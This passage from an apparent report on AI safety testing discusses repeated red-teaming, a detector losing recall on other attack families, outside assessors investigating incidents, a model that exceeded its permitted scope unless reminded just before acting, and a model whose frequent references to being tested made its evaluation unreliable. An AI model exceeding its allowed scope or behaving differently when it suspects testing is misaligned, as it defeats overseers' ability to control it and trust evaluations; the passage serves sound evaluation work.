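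Repeated red-teaming, in which testers look for new failures after each change, helps because fixing one weakness can create another. A detector for Mistral lost most of its recall on other attack families when Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one family. Rerunning old attacks would reveal that kind of damage, but not failures that nobody has thought of. And once developers have used a scenario to improve a model or monitor, a good result on it is weaker evidence. Anthropic has sensibly made its recreated incidents a standard part of testing before release, but each round also needs new scenarios, including long ones. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

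Outside assessors can look for failures that the developer didn't think to test for. Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks to investigate the incidents. Anthropic found the transcripts containing the fourth incident while gathering material for METR, before the investigation had produced any findings. Højmark and Newman argue that assessors should also examine models during training, when reasoning like GLM-5.3's matters most. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it promotes such assessments, but testing only the finished model can't show how its reasoning developed.

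Evaluators with access only to the finished model may be unable to reach any verdict. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often referred to being tested that the results would have been unreliable.
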